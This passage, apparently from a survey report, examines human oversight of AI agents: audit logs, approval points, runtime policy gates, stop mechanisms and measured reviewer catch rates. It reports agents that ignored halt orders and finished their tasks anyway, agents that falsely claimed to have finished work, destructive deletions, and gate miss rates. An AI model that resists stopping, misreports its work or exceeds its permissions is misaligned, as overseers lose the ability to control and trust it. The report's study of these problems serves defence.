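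OpenAI set the investigation's dates and agreed on its questions with METR. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and the investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, no removal affected its conclusions. Some commenters in the LessWrong thread on the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued against calling such an arrangement independent, because METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. METR acknowledges that it considered its relationships with AI companies when editing but stands by its findings. The criticism is strongest on the questions the report leaves out. OpenAI answered some questions itself in a 37-page report published the same day, according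 to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but METR did not see that report beforehand or check its claims.

### Privacy and access

Detailed records help investigators but can harm the people they describe. A trace may contain customers' letters, passwords and medical information. If an agent works alongside employees, the trace may also show what each of them did and when. Measuring how quickly reviewers respond, as IMDA advises, is a sensible check on oversight, but it is also a form of workplace monitoring. Shi and DiFranzo found that only nine of the 63 documents they audited clearly dealt with privacy or surveillance. They warn that developers and auditors may gain access to private material they do not need, and recommend that organisations state what each record is for, restrict access by role and limit how long they keep it.

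Deleting an old record from a hash chain breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by chaining a hash of the sensitive content instead of the content. The operator can later make the content unreadable and keep the hash, so an auditor can still confirm that a decision took place and what its outcome was. An ordinary hash of something short, such as a postcode, offers little privacy, since anyone can hash every possible postcode and look for a match. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest hashes that also depend on a secret key. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes another option, in which an organisation deletes old records entirely and accepts that nobody will be able to verify the log before a certain date.

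Deciding how long to keep the content is harder. The law may set a minimum, but Shah and Kathrotia want the conversation behind a stored memory kept for as long as the memory exists. If an agent stores a customer's preference for years, the shop would have to keep the original message for just as long. That helps an auditor trace a bad decision but conflicts with the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary. Nian and colleagues recognise the conflict but do not resolve it.

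Not everyone needs the whole record. Shi and DiFranzo suggest different views of the same events:

| Who | What they need |
|---|---|
| Developers | Detailed steps, errors and the state of the system |
| Operators | Current warnings and cases awaiting attention |
| Auditors | Provenance, permissions, versions of the rules and past decisions |
| Users | Important actions and what they can still change |
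| Affected third parties | The action that affected them, the authority for it, who is responsible and how to have it corrected |

Each view of an action should carry the same identifier, so that a simplified explanation leads back to the original record. If an agent refuses a customer's refund, the customer needs to know that an agent made the decision and to have the decision's identifier, so that they can tell the shop which record to check. They do not need the agent's full trace, which may include other people's data.

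## Where in a task a person decides

Records mostly help people after an agent has acted. To prevent harm, a person has to decide while the decision can still change what the agent does. The usual phrase, "human in the loop", does not specify when the person decides. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that the person could be doing any of several jobs, from setting the goal to investigating an incident, each with different information and a different delay.

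### Seven jobs

| Job | What the person sees | Time to decide | Harm they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The task and its limits | As long as they want | Anything they foresee |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps, but rarely their exact inputs | Minutes or longer, while the agent waits | Harm from a bad approach |
| Confirming one action | The exact tool call | Usually minutes, while the agent waits | Harm from that action, but not from earlier ones |
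| Watching and interrupting | Actions as they happen | Often seconds | Harm from steps the agent has not yet taken |
| Reviewing a batch | Many past actions, or a sample | Hours or days | Repeated errors, and effects that people can still repair |
| Inspecting the result | The finished work | Until someone uses it | Harm from using it, but not side effects of producing it |
| Investigating afterwards | The records and the damage | Days or weeks | Further damage and similar incidents |

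Suppose the agent in the kettle example proposes to check the policy, look up the order and refund the customer. A reviewer should approve that plan, but the plan won't show that the agent later enters €800 instead of €80. A reviewer who has to confirm the payment would see the amount, but by then the agent may have emailed the customer to promise €800. Showing a reviewer every tool call doesn't solve this either, because, as Zhu and Cai note, the call that matters may be one of hundreds.

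People seem to engage more with plans than with requests to approve single actions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not show that they judge plans better, since most single requests are probably harmless and a user may reject a sound plan just to improve it.

Batch review suits work in which a late correction is still useful. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read students' past conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. This feedback can improve later answers, but the students have already read the wrong ones. For irreversible actions such as payments, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that later review is insufficient if the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable.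 Zhu and Cai call a request that an agent makes only after an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

In practice, people combine these jobs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. They were experienced users, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers, so other people may do less.

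### Choosing approval points

A deployer can fix approval points in advance, such as before every payment. The harness can also start a review during a run if costs build up or the agent behaves unusually. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which a review pauses the action, shows the reviewer the action's context, records the decision and resumes the work based on that decision.

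*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a set limit. This rule is easy to apply, but it treats an irreversible €1 payment the same as one of €100,000.

A better rule would weigh four things: whether anyone can reverse the action, how much harm it could do, how likely it is to be wrong, and how it affects third parties. As an illustration, a deployer could require approval when:

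p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, and *d* is the probability that a reviewer would notice the error. *L* is the loss that would remain after any repair, including losses to customers and other third parties. The left side is the expected loss that requiring approval would avert. The right side, *c*, is the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay.

The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that a reviewer catches half of all errors and that review costs €1 per minute. A code merge adds the agent's changes to a shared version of a program.

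| Action | *p* | *L* | Expected loss averted | Cost of asking | Approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an ordinary project file | 1% | €1 | €0.005 | €0.25 | No |
| Merge code into a test version | 5% | €20 | €0.50 | €10 | No |
| Merge code into the live shop | 5% | €2,000 | €50 | €10 | Yes |
| Refund €80 | 2% | €80 | €0.80 | €2 | No |
| Pay €5,000 to a new supplier | 2% | €5,000 | €50 | €5 | Yes |

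For refunds, the two sides are equal at €200, so the shop could let the agent make smaller refunds without approval. The shop would also need a daily limit, because an agent that repeats one mistake can make hundreds of wrong €80 refunds. The file read needs no approval unless the file contains patient records or a password. At PocketOS, where the agent found its token in a file, keeping credentials out of its reach would have been better protection than asking Crane about every file read.

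The rule's main weakness is that nobody knows *p* or *L* exactly. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and judge 125 actions by a coding agent. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, while the "cautious" one considered 45 safe. Human reviewers may also disagree about how much risk to accept.

If a deployer can't put a price on the harm, it can still rank the actions. Bilal and colleagues propose a risk score for changes to a network:

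Risk = α × impact + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Impact is how much the change could affect, novelty is how far it differs from changes known to be safe, and coverage is how thoroughly tests exercise the parts it touches. The deployer must choose the weights α, β and γ, so the score still depends on the deployer's judgement, though it makes that judgement explicit.

An agent may also be unsure what the user wants. Bilal and colleagues would require it to ask when two different changes pass every check but would send some network traffic along different routes. Neither change is faulty, so more testing cannot settle the choice.

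While an agent waits for a person's answer, it can continue work that doesn't depend on that answer, which reduces the delay from asking. In an experiment in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), agents had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver in time, but the user had not said how soon that was. An agent could extract the current quotes and calculate the full costs before getting an answer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* likewise recommends that the harness hold only the steps that depend on an approval.

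The simple rule also ignores that each request uses up attention a later request may need. Turan simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each further one. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The lowest share was 42%, when the system sent 64% of actions. This pattern follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it in people. If reviewers do tire like this, *d* falls as the number of requests rises, and the deployer has to set its approval points together rather than one at a time.

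Better software can remove the need for some approvals. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where possible. An agent can then write emails or move files to the bin without approval, and a person only needs to approve sending the emails or emptying the bin.

### Enforcing the rule outside the model

Instructions alone cannot block a call, so the harness or the receiving program should enforce the rule. The payment tool can reject any refund above €200 that lacks a matching approval, and the code server can deny the agent permission to merge into the live version.

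Ordinary permissions usually consider one action at a time. An agent may need to read customer records and send emails, yet should not email those records to a stranger. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore propose policies that take account of everything the agent has done so far. Before each step, a policy engine looks at:

- the agent's identity and registered purpose
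- the steps it has already taken
- the action it proposes
- a shared record of relevant actions by other agents

Each policy returns a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would break that policy. For example, one policy returns 0 if the agent is sending nothing outside the organisation. Otherwise, the number depends on the most sensitive data involved in earlier steps, so data at level 4 of 5 gives 0.8. Another policy blocks an agent that has seen confidential information about a merger from working with the trading side of the same bank. The shared record matters here because two agents could break the rule together while each stays within its own permissions.

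The engine combines the numbers from all its policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The engine lets the action pass, pauses it (perhaps for approval), or blocks it and ends the task, depending on the score. If the engine fails, Kaptein and colleagues want actions blocked wherever regulation requires these safeguards.

The formula can make the engine too cautious. Ten policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.40, even though none of them indicates much risk. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It describes a product from a company where Kaptein and Khan work. In that product, the numbers indicate severity and are not yet tested probabilities. One of the example policies is also too loose, because it permits an external action if a human approval appears anywhere earlier in the run, so approval for one email could unlock another. The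 approval should name the recipient and the content.

Claude Code uses a less formal version of this approach. In its "auto mode", described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files freely and edit files inside the project, where version control lets people review the changes. A separate language model checks most other actions against more than 20 rules on such things as irreversible deletion and interference with other people's work. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to allow something dangerous. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness escalates to a person.

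In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, replacing most approval requests with this automatic gate. The gate is separate from the agent, but in tests before it became the default, it let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent can replace the person who decides on requests to go beyond those limits. The limits stay the same, so routine work within them needs no approval, and a mistake by the reviewing agent matters only when Codex asks to exceed them.

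Users can undo such protections by granting broad exceptions. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python", and such commands can do almost anything on a computer. Claude Code ignores such exceptions in auto mode.

### What a reviewer should see

An approval point is of little use if the reviewer can't tell what they are approving. Bilal and colleagues propose giving the reviewer a fixed bundle of information instead of a chat transcript. Suppose the shop's agent requests approval to change the live code that calculates refunds, so that refunds include delivery charges.

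| Item in the bundle | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | The exact lines of code before and after |
| Preconditions | Nobody else has changed the refund code since the tests ran |
| Completed checks | Results of running the new code on 500 past refunds |
| Staged release plan | Use the new code for 1% of refunds for a day, then 10%, then all |
| Rollback plan | Restore the old code if refunds exceed a set amount, and correct any wrong payments |
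| Pointers to evidence | Links to the manager's request, the refund policy and the full test results |

The staged release limits the damage if both the tests and the reviewer miss an error. The rollback plan must cover the payments as well as the code.

For PocketOS, the preconditions would have been the most useful item. If the harness had checked Railway's records to see whether the deletion would affect only staging, the precondition would have failed and Crane would have had a clear reason to refuse.

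Some items, such as the test results, should come from programs other than the agent, and the bundle should label any explanation the agent wrote as its own. Bilal and colleagues present the bundle as a design and warn that it does not by itself ensure good approval decisions.

### Capability and permission

An agent that can do a job without help doesn't have to be allowed to do it alone. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how ExxonMobil, where they work, rates capability and permission separately. C levels describe what an agent can do, and A levels, or autonomy levels, describe what it is allowed to do.

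| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives results when called, such as recognising a pattern | Does a single limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Recommends actions, which people carry out |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools for tasks that people define | Carries out multi-step work under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
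| 5 | Runs whole operations, monitoring and adapting | Acts under policies set beforehand, without routine intervention |

The capability level sets the highest permission an agent can have, so a C4 agent can receive at most A4. The company then considers the possible damage, whether people can reverse it and who is accountable, and lowers the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company must redesign the system. At A3, an action needs approval, a way to reverse it or another way to limit the harm.

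One of the company's systems can detect gaps in data from drilling sensors, work out the cause from logs and start a job to fill in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate the system at C4 because its agents together pursue a broad goal, although each agent alone is C3. They deployed it at A3, with a person who monitors the results and approves consequential repairs. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems use, or waste a lot of computing power.

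They considered A3 safe enough because people can check the repaired data against reliable records and reverse the repairs. Reversal may be harder than this suggests, because restoring a table does not correct reports that others have already produced from it. This is another reason to approve the larger jobs beforehand.

A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. Its capability is C3, but its permission is A2, so it only gives advice. Choosing the wrong equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is installed underground, and often no independent record would reveal a wrong answer.

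These examples show how a company can justify giving an agent less authority than it could use. Zheng and colleagues publish no error or incident rates for either system, so the examples don't show whether the company chose the right levels. Oddly, an A1 agent on this scale may carry out a small task while an A2 agent may only recommend, so a deployer should list the permitted actions instead of relying on the number alone.

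### Stopping an agent in mid-task

Asking an agent to stop is unreliable. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a routine check of a server's health and told them to halt after their first or second command. None of the 40 runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped. These agents never mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output. They acknowledged it every time it appeared in the conversation, but finished the task anyway. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order appeared in a command's output.

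Munirathinam then added a program to the harness that ended the loop as soon as a halt order arrived. On a simulated task with six models, the program stopped all 120 runs. Without the program, the agents stopped in only 28 of 120 runs and took 195 further actions. A perfect score was expected because the program gives the model no further turn, but the result confirms that the method worked with different models' tool calls. Most of the models are now old, and newer ones may obey more often, but a deployer has little reason to depend on that when the harness can enforce the stop.

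Users need to be able to stop their own tasks, and the deployer's operators need to be able to stop any of its agents. A mistaken pause usually only delays the work, so a deployer can let many people pause an agent and fewer restart it. If the agent has passed work to other agents, the stop has to reach them too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives responsibility for overseeing such a chain of agents to whoever operates the software that coordinates it.

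Ending the agent's loop prevents the next tool call but cannot recall one that has already left the harness. Operators can also shut down the agent's process, withdraw its credentials or cut its network connection. Withdrawing credentials works only if the receiving program checks them again, and some systems check them only at the start.

Automatic limits can act faster than a person when there are only seconds to intervene, as at PocketOS. Bilal and colleagues recommend limits on tool calls, text, time and risk. They also recommend stopping an agent when required evidence is missing, a check fails or its observations keep contradicting each other. The harness must count failed and repeated attempts, or an agent that keeps producing the same plan may never reach a limit.

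Suppose an agent is changing a customer's hotel booking and has cancelled the old room but not yet reserved the new one. Stopping it immediately would leave the customer without a room. Munirathinam's proposed standard lets an agent complete only the smallest step needed to reach a safe state, then report what it has done and why it stopped. But if the operator suspects that an attacker controls the agent, even that step may be too dangerous, and a person or another program should take over.

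It is safer to order the steps so that the agent can stop after any of them. Bilal and colleagues similarly require every intermediate state of a network change to pass the safety checks, because a half-finished update can cut off traffic even if the final settings are correct. For the hotel booking, the agent should reserve the new room before cancelling the old one, so that the customer always has a room, though they may briefly have two.

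The handover should also list any request whose outcome is unknown. If the agent has sent a payment but received no reply, someone should check with the payment provider before trying again, because a second attempt could duplicate the payment.

Resuming the task is also risky, because circumstances may have changed during the pause. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on website tasks in which the user added to, changed or withdrew a request partway through. The agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions or failed to adjust what they had already done to fit the new request. Before an agent resumes, the harness should therefore make it reread the current state and recheck the preconditions of any earlier approval. If the hotel has sold the new room during the pause, the customer's approval of the move no longer justifies cancelling the old booking.

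## How well human approval catches errors

An approval point prevents harm only if the reviewer notices that something is wrong. In three recent tests, people stopped between about 14% and 60% of the dangerous commands, coding errors and unauthorised actions that researchers showed them. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Parasuraman and Riley described overreliance on automation in 1997, long before AI agents. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the software made them think about the problem themselves.

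### How often users approve

Anthropic suspects that many Claude Code users approve permission requests by reflex, because users refuse so few of them. The company had earlier reported an approval rate of 93%. But a high rate alone can't show that people aren't looking, because a reviewer that doesn't get bored can also approve nearly everything. OpenAI reports that the separate agent that reviews requests in Codex approves 99.1% of them.

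By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some terminal commands run without approval, and 62% had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Many actions that appear to require human approval are therefore never shown to a human.

As users gain experience, they seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and interrupt it. In an Anthropic study covered by The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The share passed 40% among people with 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. These users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The figures don't show how many interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

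### Tests with planted errors

Anthropic ran the largest test, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could never run. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic gate in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

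The testers had no code or customers at risk, so an engineer working on a live system would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that are harder to see. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use an agent to write short functions. Some of the agent's code was correct, some visibly failed the automatic checks, and some had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

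Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often in ways that could not have exposed the fault. For example, one function was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

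The results varied from 8% to 75% by task, so 39% is not a general rate for code review. The results still show that an organisation can't judge oversight by how busy or confident its reviewers are.

People without a software background did somewhat better at judging everyday actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. But Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, even if it was harmless. In this group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was away.

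In a small study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that operates a web browser. They could edit its plan, watch it work and take over, but 16 of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks ended with a wrong result. On the hardest task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts were wrong.

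The most favourable evidence comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of web pages designed to manipulate users, for instance by ticking a box in advance. In it, 22 people did half of 16 tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other half, with the power to stop it. The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but its table shows better results than people working alone in ten, perfect scores under both conditions in four and worse results in two. Part of the improvement came from Operator's own behaviour, since it had avoided the trick or stopped to ask in every task when it worked alone. The supervisors often protected themselves by ending a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. They noticed slightly fewer of the tricks than when they worked alone, because they looked mainly at whatever the agent had selected.

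### Why reviewers miss errors

Habituation is the most familiar reason reviewers miss errors. They learn from each harmless request that approving is safe, and a mistake may interrupt this habit only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

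Too many requests can also lead people to stop reading them. Of the 16 participants in a study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. That may be sensible for someone who faces hundreds of requests in a session. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

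Some approval requests don't contain enough information for a good decision. In 31 of the 290 reports, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

A summary written by the agent can be worse than a bare command, because the agent may be wrong about what it did. In one session of the browser study, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held two. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers tested agents for two weeks and found several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Even an accurate summary can mislead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often justified their decision by pointing out that the agent had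 followed a reasonable process.

Reviewers may also lack the knowledge or time to judge. Beginners in the Python study fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that gap is the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it, but a reviewer with 30 seconds per request can't find or repair one.

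### Fewer and better-placed requests

A deployer can try to focus reviewers' limited attention on the riskiest actions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A tired reviewer who sees all of them and catches half of the harmful ones lets five through. Now suppose that software selects the 50 riskiest actions, which include eight of the harmful ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 90% of those eight. The reviewer stops 7.2 on average, so about three harmful actions get through, including the two that the reviewer never saw.

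In general, if *H* is the number of harmful actions, *s* the share of them that the software selects and *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches, the number that get through is:

H × (1 − s × d)

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the software can recognise most harmful actions. The table varies this assumption, then replaces the invented catch rates for the reviewer with those Anthropic measured late and early in a session.

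| What the reviewer sees | Harmful actions among them | Share caught | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, tired | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| The 50 riskiest, fresh | 8 | 90% | 2.8 |
| The 50 riskiest, fresh, with poorer selection | 5 | 90% | 5.5 |
| All 1,000, at Anthropic's late rate | 10 | 5% | 9.5 |
| The 50 riskiest, at Anthropic's early rate | 8 | 17% | 8.6 |

If the software selects only five of the harmful actions, the fresh reviewer does worse than the tired one. If even a fresh reviewer catches only 17%, cutting the number of requests barely helps.

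Yan's experiment partly tested whether people judge requests better when they see fewer of them. In one version, a model let eight of the 18 actions run and sent the other 10 to the user, including all seven that Yan judged to go beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the 59.6% among people who saw every action. This suggests that seeing fewer requests doesn't automatically help people judge each one. However, 18 requests in a few minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit over a working day.

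*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) gives modest support to having agents ask users only in risky cases. Participants perceived privacy leaks correctly 69.0% of the time when the agent did this, compared with 62.9% when it had no autonomy and 60.7% when it had full autonomy. The software that decided when to ask missed about 16% of the disclosures.

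Deployers can reduce the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut its requests by 84%. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a human about 200 times less often with its reviewing agent than when users approve actions manually.

Asking users to write their own rules in advance worked badly in Yan's study. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. This group blocked only about 40% of such actions. Yan recruited some of its members later and without random assignment, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable than in a fully randomised trial.

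*Options, Not Clicks* takes a more promising approach, based on the assumption that people will click "Always Allow". Ordinarily, that click permits any use of the tool. The paper's software, ConLeash, limits the permission to a specific boundary, so a careless click does less damage.

### Independent checkers

A checker is independent to the extent that it doesn't share the agent's information, incentives and blind spots. Claude Code's gate, for example, does not see the agent's explanations. When Anthropic showed it the agent's text and the tools' results, the gate became worse at spotting actions that exceeded the user's request. The company suspects that the agent's framing influenced it. The gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which is low enough for people to leave it on.

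A second checker adds little if it misses the same things as the first. In Anthropic's test, the gate missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only six of those. Adding the testers to the gate would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the gate's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the gate were apparently also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

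A checker built on the same model as the agent may share its weaknesses. Vaughan (2026) describes a study of 248,641 proposed code changes on GitHub in which AI reviewers made fewer comments on code from their own company's product. This is a reason for caution but does not prove bias, since the code may already have suited the reviewer's standards.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. They conclude that an independent judge reading this evidence could have caught most of the failures. They did not run such a judge, and a language model did the analysis, so the results estimate how often a checker could see evidence of an error, not how often it would catch the error.

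### AI-assisted review and automatic approval

AI can also help human reviewers instead of replacing them, but the evidence from code review is mixed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code. Developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from humans. They may have ignored some good advice, but it's hard to tell how much. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a developer of an AI reviewer said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge whether a review comment was correct.

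An AI reviewer that raises too many false alarms recreates the problem of too many requests. People bypass a noisy system, so OpenAI designed its code reviewer to make fewer but more accurate comments and accepted that it would miss some faults.

A clearer display does not necessarily make people's judgements more accurate either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the wrong answer.

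Automatic approval of low-risk work has some of the best results in practice. AI tools helped raise the number of code changes per developer at Meta by 51%, while the time available for review stayed the same. Meta's RADAR system estimates how risky each change is and approves the safer ones without a human. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 into use. These caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate for human-reviewed changes. RADAR left the risky changes to humans, so the lower rate doesn't show that it reviews better than a person. The rate does support the assumption that RADAR can tell safe changes from risky ones, which is the assumption that matters most in the example of the 1,000 actions.

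### Naming a safety lead

Adding reviewers can fail if each assumes that another is looking after safety. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this in teams made up only of AI agents. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model.

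With three of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 35 to 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. With the other two, the gap was five points or less. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

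In the most effective arrangements, the manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. This raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 points over the ordinary team, and adding a written safety specification brought the increase to 32 points. The combination was also the most reliable measure in a second task, which was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, though it only partly closed the gap for one model.

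The experiment is some evidence against the idea that another round of review always helps. It doesn't show that naming a human safety lead would work equally well, because the lead was an AI agent and all the models came from Anthropic.

### Approval for high-stakes actions

Critics argue that human approval often gives false comfort. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, concludes from the 93% approval rate that the human in the loop is not working as a meaningful safety control. The rate alone can't support that conclusion, but Anthropic's experiment is much stronger evidence for it. People also seem unaware of the problem. Yan's participants reported a high sense of control under all three arrangements, including the one that let through the most unrequested actions. Zhu and Cai warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control", and the same applies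 to an approve button. A company may meet a legal duty to assign an overseer even if that overseer misses most errors.

The case for approval is that some decisions depend on things only a person knows. When Claude Code's gate failed to stop a dangerous action in a real session, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and could have said so immediately if asked. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews each action carefully. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends a preview, confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact actions, while low-risk ones may need only a log and a later check.

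Both positions are compatible with asking a person about a few consequential actions and leaving the rest to gates. But none of these experiments tested the case defenders of approval have in mind, where a qualified person with enough time reviews a few high-stakes actions on a system they are responsible for. It is plausible but unproven that approval is the most reliable safeguard in that case.

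Shi and DiFranzo distinguish between controls that exist on paper, controls that operate during a task, and controls that change the outcome. A deployer can test whether its human review changes the outcome by occasionally inserting dangerous requests that cannot run, as Anthropic did, and counting how many its reviewers refuse. If they approve most of them, the deployer should not let the agent take actions whose safety depends on that approval.

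## Which actions can be undone

Human approval matters most before an irreversible action, so a deployer has to know which actions are irreversible. This is harder to work out because people use "rollback" for three different operations.

### Three operations called rollback

Suppose the shop's agent is replacing a customer's broken kettle. It reserves a new one and emails the customer to promise delivery on Friday, then finds that no courier can deliver before Monday. Restoring the agent's own state would return its conversation and memory to a snapshot from before the mistake. Compensating for the half-finished workflow would mean cancelling the reservation so that the kettle goes back on sale. After either step, the customer would still expect a delivery on Friday. Reversing that outside effect takes another email, which may come too late if the customer has already arranged to be at home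 that day.

Ding and colleagues counted these three kinds of rollback together in their survey. They consider the third the most important because no change inside the agent can repair an irreversible effect.

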